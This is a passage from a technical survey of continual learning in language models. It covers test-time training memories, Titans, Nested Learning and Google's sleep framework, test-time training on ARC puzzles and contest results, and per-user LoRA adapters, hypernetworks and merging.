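Ordinary training also compresses text into a fixed space, and it copes with trillions of tokens. Sun and colleagues therefore made the hidden state a small neural network and trained it on each token as it arrived. They called this a test-time training layer. Its update rule is

W_t = W_(t−1) − η∇ℓ(W_(t−1); x_t)

Here W_t is the memory's weights after token x_t, ∇ℓ is the slope of its loss, and η is the learning rate. This is a normal training step, except that it happens while the model is in use. The memory is trained to produce the right value for each key, and the loss is the squared error. To look something up later, the model feeds the memory a query.

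Take a memory with a single weight, w, which it multiplies by the key. It starts at 0, and the first token has key 1 and value 2. The loss is (w − 2)², and its slope is 2(w − 2) = −4. With η = 0.25, the new weight is

w = 0 − 0.25 × (−4) = 1.

If the same pair comes up again, the slope is −2 and w moves to 1.5. Each repetition halves the remaining error.

If a later token has the same key but the value −2, the weight moves halfway from 1.5 to −2 and ends at −0.25. One conflicting token has then erased both earlier lessons. A larger memory can avoid this if the keys are different enough. With two weights and the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), each lesson changes only its own weight. But if each key has d numbers, a memory that only multiplies keys by weights can keep at most d lessons completely separate.

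Before release, the developer trains the rest of the network in the usual way, including the parts that turn tokens into keys, values and queries. This training takes the memory's updates into account, so the network learns to produce keys and values that make the memory useful for predicting text. This is a form of meta-learning, which means training a system to get better at learning.

Sun and colleagues tested models with 125 million to 1.3 billion weights. The models' predictions kept improving with longer text, past the length at which Mamba's stopped. Their main weakness was speed, because each update depends on the one before, which prevents the hardware from working on many tokens at once. As a compromise, the team updated the memory in batches of 16 tokens. The version with the more powerful memory was still slow, and the team left open whether its benefits would ever justify the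 extra time.

### Surprise, momentum and forgetting

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, added two terms to the update:

S_t = β_t S_(t−1) − η_t ∇ℓ(M_(t−1); x_t)

M_t = (1 − α_t) M_(t−1) + S_t

M_t stands for the memory's weights. The slope, ∇ℓ, measures surprise, because it is large when a token's value is far from what the memory would have produced. The β term is momentum, which carries some of that surprise over to later tokens, on the theory that what follows a surprising event is often worth remembering even if it is not surprising itself. The α term makes the memory forget by shrinking all its weights.

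Suppose the one-weight memory receives key 1 with value 2 twice, with learning rate η = 0.25, momentum β = 0.5 and forgetting rate α = 0.1. The first token moves the memory to 1, as before. At the second, S is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1, so the memory moves to 0.9 × 1 + 1 = 1.9, compared with 1.5 without momentum or forgetting. Once the momentum has faded, forgetting at this rate would shrink a stored value to 12% of its size in 20 tokens, which would make the memory useless for a long document. Titans therefore computes all three settings separately for each token. It can keep α near 0 to preserve the memory's contents, or raise it to 1 to clear them when the subject changes.

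The Titans models had 170 million to 760 million weights. At the largest size, the best versions averaged 52.5% on a set of language and common-sense tests, against 48.6% for a transformer and 51.4% for the best rival design. The gain was much larger when a model had to find one planted item in 16,000 tokens of other text. On the hardest version of this test, the test-time training layer and two other recurrent designs scored zero. Titans scored 80.6% with its memory alone and 95.2% with its memory feeding into attention.

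Other researchers had trouble checking these results. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, attributes the difficulty to missing code and to several design choices that the original paper left unclear. Behrouz and colleagues had said they intended to release the code soon.

### Parts that update at different rates

In an ordinary transformer, the information stored by attention changes with every token, while the trained weights never change after release. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) treats these as the two ends of a scale of update speeds and adds blocks that update at speeds in between. Each block in the chain adds up its weight changes over a set number of tokens, then applies them together. Suppose one block updates every 100 tokens and another every 10,000, and a user's text includes a 200-token digression. The fast block may update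 twice on nothing but the digression. The digression makes up only 2% of the tokens used for the slow block's next update, so the slow block may retain what the fast block has lost.

The researchers combined this chain with a modified Titans memory in a model named HOPE. As HOPE processes text, it also changes the parts that compute its keys, values, learning rate and forgetting rate, so it adjusts how it learns as well as what it stores. They trained versions with 760 million and 1.3 billion weights from scratch. The larger one averaged 58.0% on language and common-sense tests, compared with 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for a transformer. Removing the chain of blocks lowered the score by only 0.8 points, while holding the part that computes the values fixed lowered it by 3.0. Different update rates therefore contributed little to these scores, though the tests did not involve learning over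 time.

To test continual learning, the team converted Llama 3 models, with up to eight billion weights, by letting some of their blocks update at different rates. After further training on 15 billion tokens, the converted models learned to sort short texts into categories, such as 77 kinds of question from bank customers. This was a class-incremental test, the hardest of the three versions van de Ven and colleagues describe. HOPE beat the same Llama models using in-context learning, as well as elastic weight consolidation and a method with a separate external learner.

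A second test used Manchu and Kalamang, two languages the models had not seen in pretraining. With in-context learning, a model could translate either language into English after studying only that one. After it studied one and then the other, its translation performance fell almost to where it had been before it studied either. HOPE with three extra levels of memory nearly matched the scores that in-context learning had reached on one language at a time.

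The recall tests, with models trained from scratch, show what compression costs. These are the percentages of correct answers at 16,000 tokens:

| Item to find | Transformer | Titans | HOPE | HOPE with full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passkey | 79.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A number | 94.2 | 75.4 | 78.2 | 94.4 |
| A long random code | 40.8 | 21.2 | 24.8 | 42.4 |
| One line among many similar ones | 61.4 | 8.2 | 14.8 | 60.8 |

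HOPE did at least as well as Titans on every task, but without full attention it missed most of the details that were hard to tell apart. Adding full attention let it recover them, but also made the computing resources it needed grow with the length of the input, which a fixed-size memory was supposed to avoid.

HOPE also did well on questions whose answers depended on facts scattered through as many as ten million tokens, far beyond the length at which GPT-4 failed. However, the researchers had fine-tuned HOPE, but not GPT-4, for this test, and they note that small models, including HOPE, can do much worse without fine-tuning.

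In *Introducing Nested Learning*, Google's blog post about the work, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) wrote that it aimed to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. The paper concludes more modestly that forgetting is not "solved" in general, because a network with limited capacity has to lose something to make room.

### A phase for consolidation

Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published on 27 October 2026, presents the most developed version of this approach. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) had already described the method in June in *Language Models Need Sleep*, a version of which had been public since September 2025. Researchers outside Google were also exploring the idea. According to Turing Post's *Continual Learning Is Back, and It’s About to Put Models to Sleep*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon and the University of Maryland on whether language models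 need sleep appeared about a week before the June paper.

Slow updates only postpone forgetting, because new material still has to fit into the same weights. Updates can also coincide. If one block updates every 1,000 tokens and the next every 10,000, every tenth update of the fast block happens at the same time as an update of the slow one, and both may overwrite the same lesson. The sleep framework adds a step before each update to save what the fast block is about to lose:

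1. The system calculates the fast block's next update but doesn't apply it.
2. It sets up a second version of the model with that update in place and a small set of new weights in the slower block. It trains only the new weights, until the second version behaves as the original does.
3. It applies the update for real, switches on the new weights, and clears any weights that earlier sleeps had added to the fast block.

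The model takes in little or no new material during sleep, so the two versions generate the training text themselves. The old weights in the slower block stay frozen, which protects the knowledge they already store. At first, the new weights stored the knowledge but the model used it poorly, so the researchers added reinforcement learning that rewards the second version for continuing a text as the original would.

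Lessons can move in this way from faster blocks to slower ones, much as the hippocampus is thought to pass memories to the cortex. But each sleep uses up new weights, and the slowest block has no slower one to pass its lessons to. Behrouz and colleagues suggest building spare weights into the model and switching them on when needed, though these would eventually run out.

In the second phase of sleep, called "dreaming", the model writes practice texts about the new material, with some unrelated knowledge mixed in at random to encourage new connections. The system trains a separate copy of the model on each selected text and tests the copy. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write the kinds of text that raised a copy's score. Dreaming builds on SEAL, an earlier method in which a model writes its own training material.

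In one experiment, models had to absorb passages of text and then answer questions without seeing the passages again. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning without dreaming | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| Full sleep, four levels of memory | 48.9 | 46.2 |

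Most of the improvement came from dreaming, and SEAL had already achieved much of it. Consolidation helped more when there was more to learn, which is encouraging, but even then it added only a few points. After 200 passages, the best model still got more than half of the 974 questions wrong, although a Chinese news report on IT之家 was headlined *告别知识截止日* ("goodbye to the knowledge cutoff", 2026).

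Other results are positive but small. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, consolidation raised Qwen3-8B's score from 73.8% to 79.2%, while the best rival method reached 76.6%. Without the extra weights, the model still scored 78.2%. On a set of visual puzzles, the full method scored 80% and SEAL 72.5%, but the test had only eight puzzles, so each was worth 12.5 points.

### What the experiments leave untested

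Test-time training layers and Titans reset their memory to the same initial state at the start of each sequence, losing what they learned from the last one. *Nested Learning* classifies both as in-context learning for this reason. Such a memory could support continual learning within a single very long session, but an AI video editor would not carry experience from one client to the next. The advantage of resetting is that it returns the model to the version its developer tested, which sleep does not do.

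Most of the tests measure recall, prediction of text, classification or short exam questions. Learning to translate comes closest to a skill, but the researchers chose the languages and supplied the study material. Transformer pointed out that Google had not tested whether HOPE could acquire new skills in real-world settings. The sleep experiments didn't test this either, since none of them had a model do a job for weeks and get better at it.

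Bing Liu told Transformer that the idea behind Nested Learning "was already around" and that the researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". His first point is fair, since *Titans* traces the idea of a network with writable weights to work from 1992. Dreaming partly meets Liu's requirement that a system gather its own training data, because the model writes some of its practice texts. But researchers still choose the passages, and the reward depends on a test with known answers, which an editor lacks when a client says only that an episode "felt slow".

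Liu also worried about control. When several learning systems run in parallel, he said, it is hard to know which one caused a mistake. A lesson that has passed through three blocks during sleep would be harder to trace than a sentence in a skill file.

The roboticist Chris Paxton thought HOPE "far from use on anything more than toy tasks", given that it had at most 1.3 billion weights while Gemini 3 Pro had an estimated trillion. The converted Llama models had up to eight billion weights, still less than a hundredth of that estimate. Recurrent memories have often looked good in small models, so results at this size are weak evidence of whether the advantage would last in larger ones. Asked how far the work had brought the field towards continual learning, Behrouz said that it might turn out to be enough, "but I doubt that".

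### One rule at many speeds

Nested Learning weakens the piecemeal view of memory. If the same update rule can provide both short-term and long-term storage, engineers may not have to invent the two separately, and a better rule could improve both at once. There is some evidence for this, since adding levels improved HOPE's results on two quite different tasks, the two-language test and questions about long patient records.

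An update rate mainly determines how long a lesson lasts, not whether it was worth learning. Surprise is a poor guide to what is worth learning, because a corrupted file is very surprising and a client's usual preferences are not, although training can teach a network to discount some kinds of noise. The update rate also doesn't turn a remembered fact into a skill. To make knowledge last, the Google team kept the range of update rates but added spare weights, imitation training and dreaming. Dreaming contributed most to learning new facts. The evidence for a single mechanism would be much stronger if adding more levels alone made a model like HOPE better at an unfamiliar job.

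## Training briefly on each new problem

Google's sleeping models wrote practice texts about passages they had to remember. Two years earlier, a team at MIT had used a similar method to help a model solve puzzles. For each new kind of puzzle, their system turned the puzzle's examples into practice problems, trained on them, and answered. It then discarded the training, so the skill it had acquired while in use was gone by the next puzzle.

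### A puzzle with its own rule

The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle usually shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids, and a single rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might turn the largest block red and leave everything else the same. The solver then gets a new grid and has two attempts to draw the output with every cell correct.

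As Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) recount in *Continual-ARC*, Chollet argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skill. ARC therefore gives each puzzle its own rule and requires only basic notions such as objects and counting, so knowing many facts helps little. Training a model on thousands of puzzles in the same style still helps, even though developers haven't seen the rules it will be tested on, and the best contest teams have all done some version of this.

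### Making practice puzzles

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, started with a Llama model that they had already fine-tuned on artificial puzzles. Suppose it faces a puzzle with four examples, A to D. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Hide the output of D and use A, B and C as the examples. This makes a smaller puzzle with a known answer. Hiding each output in turn gives four of these, and changing the order of the examples gives more.
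2. Rotate, flip or recolour every grid in a practice puzzle in the same way. Swapping red and blue throughout, for instance, gives a puzzle in which the largest block turns blue. The team used up to 250 practice puzzles for each real one.
3. Train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen model, on the practice puzzles.
4. Show the model several rotated and flipped versions of the real puzzle, undo the change in each answer, and take a vote. The two most popular answers become the two attempts.
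5. Discard the adapter and start the next puzzle with the original model.

If a practice puzzle has input grids x and output grids y, the training in step 3 minimizes

L = −Σ log p(y_k | x₁, y₁, …, x_(k−1), y_(k−1), x_k), summed from k = 2.

Here p is the probability that the model gives the right output for grid k after seeing all the earlier pairs. The sum starts at 2 because nobody could work out the rule without an example.

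This method is called test-time training. The memory layers of Sun and colleagues go by the same name, but they update on any text they process, while this method needs examples with answers.

Akyürek and colleagues measured the contribution of most of the steps on 80 puzzles, using a model with one billion weights:

| Version | Puzzles solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 29 |
| Trained only on the hidden output, not on the other examples' outputs | 26 |
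| One adapter shared by all the puzzles | 22 |
| Trained on single pairs instead of small puzzles | 18 |
| No rotations, flips or recolourings | 13 |
| No test-time training | 5 |

Voting also helped a great deal, bringing the score close to what it would have been if the model had picked the right answer whenever any version of the puzzle produced it.

On the full public set of 400 puzzles, a model with eight billion weights scored 18.3% without test-time training and voting, and 47.1% with them. When Akyürek and colleagues combined their method with another team's model and program-writing system, the score reached 61.9%, slightly above the human average of 60.2%. The score fell to 47.5% on hidden puzzles. The public puzzles may have been a little easier, or some may have been in the training data, since anyone can download them.

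The training seems to teach the rule itself. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports a version of the experiment with wrong answers in the examples. The grids looked much the same, but the gain vanished and the model solved only 2% of the puzzles.

The method also improves results on ordinary text, though by less. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 27 tasks such as matching brackets or putting adjectives in the right order. With ten worked examples of each task, Akyürek and colleagues raised the average score from 50.5% to 57.8%, even though the text examples couldn't be rotated or recoloured. Scores on some tasks rose by more than 20 points, but the score for evaluating logical expressions, which takes several steps of calculation, fell.

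A shared adapter helped on these tasks, whereas on ARC it had reduced the number of puzzles solved by seven. This is probably because each text task comes with its own instructions, while ARC puzzles all look alike. Without a cue to tell puzzles apart, the same weights have to fit conflicting rules, as in the two-weight network without its cue.

### From test-time training to frozen models

The ARC Prize Foundation runs a yearly contest in which programs must solve hidden puzzles without internet access. A team called the ARChitects won in 2024 with 53.5%, using much the same method as the MIT group. The 2025 contest moved to ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles may combine several interacting rules or contain symbols that have a meaning only within that puzzle. NVARC won with 24.03%. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) reports that NVARC followed the ARChitects' design and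 trained a new adapter for each puzzle on 128 altered copies of its examples. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) notes that the third-place team also fine-tuned its model on each puzzle.

Commercial reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were already ahead by then. ARC Prize put the best of them at 37.6%, for $2.20 a puzzle, while NVARC's entry cost $0.20. Contest entries have to run on four modest graphics chips for at most 12 hours and get through 240 puzzles, which leaves

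4 × 12 × 60 / 240 = 12 minutes of one chip per puzzle.

Nguyen and Trinh's 2026 experiments suggest that test-time training was not the best use of those 12 minutes. On the contest hardware, their improved version of NVARC averaged 33.06% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Without training on individual puzzles, a reasoning model with 27 billion weights scored 44.03%, and a larger one that could write and check programs scored 56.67%. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) then reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard using agents that were built on the same larger model and wrote and tested a program for each puzzle.

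The contest ended on 4 December 2026 with four teams above 85%, led by Yi-Chia Chen at 91.25%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and "test-time adaptation", which can mean taking notes as well as changing weights. ARC Prize reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% outside the contest, where cost matters less.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small video games. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal, so it has to learn by experimenting. Its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people playing for the first time. The best verified score was 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, and GPT-6.2 has since reached 100%.

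Much of that jump came from letting models remember what they had done. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% at best when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9% when the surrounding software also preserved its reasoning from one move to the next. Frieder's agents scored 75.56% on these games under much tighter limits by keeping files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. They were not trained on the test games.

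Test-time training contributes little or nothing to the best current scores. It helped most with small models that couldn't work out the rule by reasoning, and in the MIT experiments it made a one-billion-weight model perform as well as one three times its size. Reasoning models can now learn a rule from a few examples without it. They don't retain the rule afterward either, unless someone saves their notes.

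### A score instead of answers

Open research problems don't come with worked examples, but a computer can often score a proposed solution, for instance by timing a piece of code. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (January 2026), Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues used such scores to train a model with reinforcement learning on one problem at a time.

The researchers used an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and a few hundred dollars of computing per problem, and set records on almost every problem they tried. They improved the best known bound on a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and produced code for graphics chips that ran up to twice as fast as the previous best. The new bound was a small advance compared with the proofs that AI systems produced later in the year. But earlier systems of this kind had searched for solutions by prompting a model whose weights stayed fixed, so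 the result shows that changing the weights can help on problems where nobody knows the answer.

The researchers wanted one excellent solution and did not mind whether the model got better at anything else. A model trained on one Erdős problem may be of little use on the next.

### Which limits could go

The fixed format seems helpful but not necessary. Rotating and recolouring the examples more than doubled the number of ARC puzzles solved, but the method also improved scores on text tasks without those changes. An AI video editor could probably use a version of it too. Given the raw footage and final cuts of five old episodes, it could hide one cut and practise reproducing it from that episode's footage and the other four pairs.

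The need for answers or scores is harder to avoid, because training needs a target to adjust the weights towards. From old episodes, the editor would learn how the host has cut episodes so far. To learn why viewers leave during the sponsor's message, it would also need the viewing figures and a way to try alternatives.

Throwing the adapter away is a sensible choice in a contest, where the hidden puzzles don't come back and there is little reason to remember their rules. It also keeps training on one puzzle from interfering with another, as happened with the shared adapter. The choice makes less sense in a job, where similar problems keep coming up.

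Lenton and colleagues built a test for that situation. Their system meets 25 ARC puzzles over 200 rounds. Each puzzle returns several times, after gaps, with the same rule but new grids. A wrong answer or a request for another example costs one point, and failing to solve a puzzle costs 16. Afterwards, the researchers freeze the system and test it on new grids for the 25 puzzles and on 100 puzzles it has never seen. They compare its costs with those of the same system when it keeps nothing between rounds. These are the savings for Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion weights:

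| What the system kept | Saving on puzzles it had met (%) | Saving on unseen puzzles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Notes it chose to write | −1 | −1 |
| Every example it had paid for | 37 | −1 |
| A tested program for each puzzle | 65 | 3 |
| An adapter, updated between rounds | 57 | 29 |

Saved programs were the best way to remember a rule, but only the adapter clearly helped with new ones. With the adapter, the model solved 47 to 52 of the 100 unseen puzzles. Without it, the model solved 18 using the same software tools and 31 using none, so part of what it had learned was how to handle the tools. That doesn't explain the whole gain, because even the lowest score with the adapter was 16 puzzles higher than the score without tools. When the adapter learned from two users with different puzzles, the saving on unseen puzzles rose to 40%, but four users brought no further gain.

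This is some of the best evidence that notes can't replace every kind of learning in the weights. But it comes from a small model on the easiest set of ARC puzzles, and stronger models write better notes. With expert advice on what to save, GLM-5.3 Flash cut its costs by 74% on puzzles it had seen before, though the reduction on new ones was still too small to distinguish from chance.

Keeping the adapter also required a different kind of training. Qwen learned by imitating GLM-5.3 Flash, a stronger model that had been given expert advice, whereas the MIT system learned from practice puzzles it made itself. Lenton and colleagues also tried two kinds of training without a teacher, reinforcement learning and having the model learn from its own improved answers, but neither worked. A company could use a teacher to improve its cheaper models, but its strongest model would have no better model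 to imitate.

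## A small set of trained weights for each user

An adapter is small enough that a company could keep one for every user instead of discarding it after each problem. The company would store a single copy of the large model and add a user's adapter whenever that user made a request. The main alternative for personalization, which is much simpler, is to find some of the user's past writing and put it in the context window.

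### Two thin matrices

Most adapters use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). A language model does most of its work by multiplying lists of numbers by matrices, which are large grids of weights. LoRA freezes a matrix W and adds the product of two thin ones, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. Together they contain

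8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536

weights, or 1/256 as many. A reduces the 4,096 numbers entering the layer to eight, and B turns those eight into a correction to the 4,096 numbers coming out. B starts at zero, so the adapted model behaves exactly like the original until training changes it.

Adapters save a lot of storage. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, took up 350 gigabytes, while an adapter for it could take up 35 megabytes. A hundred customized versions would need 35 terabytes as full copies, but about 354 gigabytes as one model with a hundred adapters.

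A company can run an adapter by adding BA to W in advance, which takes no extra time per request but makes it hard to process different users' requests together. It can also keep the adapters separate and apply each one to its own user's text, which takes a little extra computation. GeekPark's *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了* (2026), an article on Chinese work in continual learning, reports that the hosting company Fireworks AI can already keep hundreds of adapters on one base model and pick one for each request. Separate adapters should avoid most of the hundredfold penalty that Patel expected for a lone user with private weights, because users still share nearly all of the computation.

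### Adapters against past text

*Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (Tan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gave each user a private adapter and tested it on LaMP, a benchmark in which the right answer depends on the person. Its tasks include guessing which tag someone would give a film and writing a headline as a particular journalist would. For each task, the researchers chose the 100 users with the longest histories. The average length of these histories ranged from 56 tagged films to 960 product reviews, depending on the task. The researchers first trained Llama 2, with seven billion weights, on other people's data so that it could already do the tasks.

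These are the results when retrieval supplies the four past items most similar to the request. For the writing tasks, the score measures how many words the model's text shares with the person's own text.

| Task | No personalization | Retrieval | Adapter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film tags (% correct) | 47.8 | 62.2 | 60.0 | 64.5 |
| News categories (% correct) | 78.7 | 83.2 | 81.0 | 83.8 |
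| Citations (% correct) | 65.9 | 69.1 | 68.3 | 72.3 |
| Headlines (word overlap) | 18.6 | 19.8 | 19.1 | 19.9 |
| Paper titles (word overlap) | 47.6 | 49.9 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Tweets (word overlap) | 52.7 | 56.2 | 53.9 | 58.1 |
| Product ratings (average error in stars) | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Retrieval beat the adapter on five of the seven tasks, and using both worked best on every task except the ratings. The adapter did best there, probably because a reviewer's harshness shows up across hundreds of reviews and is hard to judge from four.

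Adapters can also work better than retrieval when nothing in the user's past resembles the current request. Tan and colleagues repeated some tests with only the 100 least relevant items from each user's history. On paper titles, retrieving one item scored 47.5, no better than no personalization, while the adapter scored 49.3. On tweets, retrieval still scored higher than the adapter, perhaps because any past tweet shows how a person writes.

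*WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result for tweets. It tested a different model on people unlike the users in the training data. Putting a person's whole history in the context window raised the tweet score from 51.1 to 60.8, while a private adapter left it at 51.1. Private adapters were also slightly worse than full histories at sorting and tagging for these users, though slightly better for typical users.

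New users gain very little from a private adapter. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* that with one past article per user, the adapter chose the right news category 79.3% of the time, compared with 78.3% without personalization. A full history raised the adapter's accuracy only to 80.1%, while retrieval reached 81.7%.

### How much of an adapter is personal?

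Sui and colleagues suspected that private adapters waste most of their weights learning the same things. They found the 32 patterns of change that best described one set of adapters. On four tasks, these patterns accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in other people's adapters, compared with less than 1% for 32 random patterns.

They then built a system that learns the common part once, by training a bank of 32 small components on many users' data and then freezing them. For each request, it combines four of these components, chosen based on the user's history and the request. For a new user, it trains only eight weights, which take up 16 bytes. A private adapter in the same experiments had 4.19 million weights, the same number as in 64 matrices of the size worked out above.

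The eight-number system beat private adapters on all six tasks tested. It got 64.5% of film tags right, compared with 61.9% for the adapters, and it got 80.6% of news categories right when given one past article. For 1,024 users, it would need about 151 megabytes, while the adapters would need 8.6 gigabytes. This suggests that personalization, at least on these tasks, mostly means choosing among things the model can already do.

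### What an adapter can absorb

An adapter needs more weights to learn more material. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared adapters with full fine-tuning, which changes all the model's weights. After training on 20 billion tokens of programming text, a model with a rank-256 adapter scored 0.617 on tests of its older abilities, while a fully fine-tuned one scored 0.545. After training on mathematics, the two scores were almost equal, at 0.616 and 0.613. The adapters also learned less of the new material.

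*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that adapters forgot less even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, so the protection isn't just a side effect of learning less. However, adapters forgot more at high learning rates. Plain LoRA can still do substantial damage. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), a penalty on changes that mattered to older abilities, similar to elastic weight consolidation, recovered about four percentage points. If each user has a private adapter, the damage is limited to that user, and removing the adapter restores the original model.

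*LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, gave a more favourable account of what adapters can learn. The company tested ranks from 1 to 512 and found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, provided that the adapters covered all the layers and had enough capacity. Learning slowed when a dataset exceeded that capacity.

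By a rough count, the two studies differ because only one used more text than its adapter could store. Earlier research found that a network can store about two bits per weight, and memorizing ordinary text takes at most about one bit per token. A rank-256 adapter on an eight-billion-weight Llama model has 700 million weights, so it could store about 1.4 billion bits, far too few for 20 billion tokens. But the product reviewers in LaMP had written about 200,000 tokens each, and an adapter with 4.19 million weights could store about 40 times as many bits as that text would need. One person's history is therefore unlikely to fill an adapter.

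Reinforcement learning needs even less adapter capacity. Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. If each attempt provides one bit of information, right or wrong, the total is about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for the model had three million weights. In the experiments, rank-1 adapters did as well as full fine-tuning. Small adapters can therefore improve a skill, in addition to storing preferences, if the attempts can be scored reliably.

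### Writing the weights in one step

Developers usually make a private adapter by training repeatedly on the user's history, so the total computation grows with every user. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) proposes instead using a second network, called a hypernetwork, to output the adapter's weights directly. The developer trains the hypernetwork once, on many people, and can then produce a new user's adapter in a single pass. The results can be worse, however. In the comparison by Sui and colleagues, this method got 52.1% of film tags right, well below the private adapters.

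*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to documents. It builds on context distillation, which Patel suggested for moving a week's work into a model's weights. Here, context distillation trains an adapter to minimize the KL divergence between the model's answers with the document in its context and its answers without it. This took over 100 seconds for a short passage. The Doc-to-LoRA hypernetwork, trained on millions of passages to predict the resulting adapter, produced one in less than a second.

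On one test with short passages, the adapted model reached 82.5% of the score of a model with the passage in its context. On three sets of longer documents, the figure was about 85% for one and about half for the other two. An adapter could also interfere with unrelated knowledge. The researchers turned a book chapter into an adapter and asked the model questions unrelated to the chapter. It scored 0.126, compared with 0.175 when it had the same chapter in its context. They suspect that the hypernetwork had learned to treat every question as being about the document, because every question in its training was.

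The WASP system can also update a user's adapter as their history grows. Its hypernetwork keeps a fixed-size summary of each user, processes only the new data, and generates a new adapter. This uses 8.7 megabytes per user, however long the history. With 20,000 tokens of history, retraining a private adapter took over 100 times as much computation per update as WASP. In a partly artificial test where users changed their minds about film genres, WASP was right about all the changed preferences and 99.7% of the others. On real product reviews, updating step by step raised the word-overlap score only from 32.9 to 33.6.

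Cartridges, a 2025 method by Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, replaces the keys and values that a transformer stores for each token of a document with a much smaller set, trained by context distillation when computers would otherwise be idle. As Charakorn and colleagues note, this doesn't put the information into the model's weights, but it greatly reduces the memory the model needs. They also trained a hypernetwork to produce these smaller sets. With a set the size of the keys and values for just 20 tokens, the model could almost always find a number planted in a text of up to 8,000 tokens.

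### A model that knows one company

Engram, a start-up that raised $98 million, wants to sell this kind of learning to organizations. Its founders include Dan Biderman, the lead author of *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. Its launch announcement describes models that study an organization in advance and form "a compact, continuously improving memory unique to each customer". Biderman contrasts this with current AI, which improves only when the developer releases a better model. An Engram job advertisement mentions storing "per-user model weights" and regularly preparing data for continual training, which suggests that Engram updates the weights periodically rather than after each remark.

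General Catalyst's *Our Investment in Engram* says that updating a model's weights is far more efficient than feeding it the same material in every session. That is plausible for knowledge that people consult thousands of times, though General Catalyst has a financial stake in Engram. According to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*, Engram's work with Microsoft 365 was still a pilot in August 2026.

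### What stays with one user

If one client's AI video editor learns a better way to clean up sound, the other clients' editors don't improve. In the sudden-arrival argument, by contrast, copies pool everything they learn. Even Sui and colleagues' shared bank only passes lessons from earlier users to later ones, because the developer freezes it before the new users arrive.

Merging adapters to pool their lessons can erase what each one learned. Suppose each adapter has a single number in B and a single number in A. If one user's product BA is 2 and another's is −2, their average is 0, and both users lose their personalization. Merging can fail even when the two products are the same. If one user has B = 1 and A = 2, and the other has B = −1 and A = −2, both products are 2, but averaging the Bs and the As separately gives 0 × 0 = 0.

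Methods in use are more sophisticated than this, but their results are mixed. Sui and colleagues tested one that merges other users' adapters, then refines the result for a new person. It got 52.6% of film tags right, against 61.9% for private adapters, but roughly matched them on headlines and paper titles. A safer way to combine adapters is to take a majority vote of their answers. GeekPark describes an experiment by the Chinese laboratory Mind Lab in which one adapter solved 36.4% of a set of contest mathematics problems and a vote of 198 adapters solved 48.7%. Repeated attempts with the same adapter reached 43.8%, so the adapters had learned somewhat different things. However, voting requires running the model with every adapter.

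Old adapters may be useless with a new base model, because BA is a correction to a particular W, and the new model has different weights and often matrices of a different size. Old notes still work. A company that kept its users' records could train new adapters. Hypernetworks need retraining too. Training the one in Doc-to-LoRA took five days on eight high-end graphics chips, for a model with only two billion weights.

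### Could personalization be solved first?

Personalization could plausibly become good enough for most users while general skill learning remains unsolved. It needs little data and little storage, and a person's past choices provide the right answers to train on. The evidence is still narrow, because LaMP tests each person on only one kind of task. Even the best systems here got about a third of the film tags wrong. Tan and colleagues warn that people's interests change and can conflict, and their private adapters had no special way to handle this.

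The two abilities can use the same kind of weights, though. Mind Lab's Macaron V1 has separate adapters for conversation, agent work, programming and building interfaces, all on one frozen model. Its developers can add another adapter for a new skill, but they still have to choose the skill and find a way to train it, and a user's history may contain no examples of it.

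## Updating the shared model from experience in use

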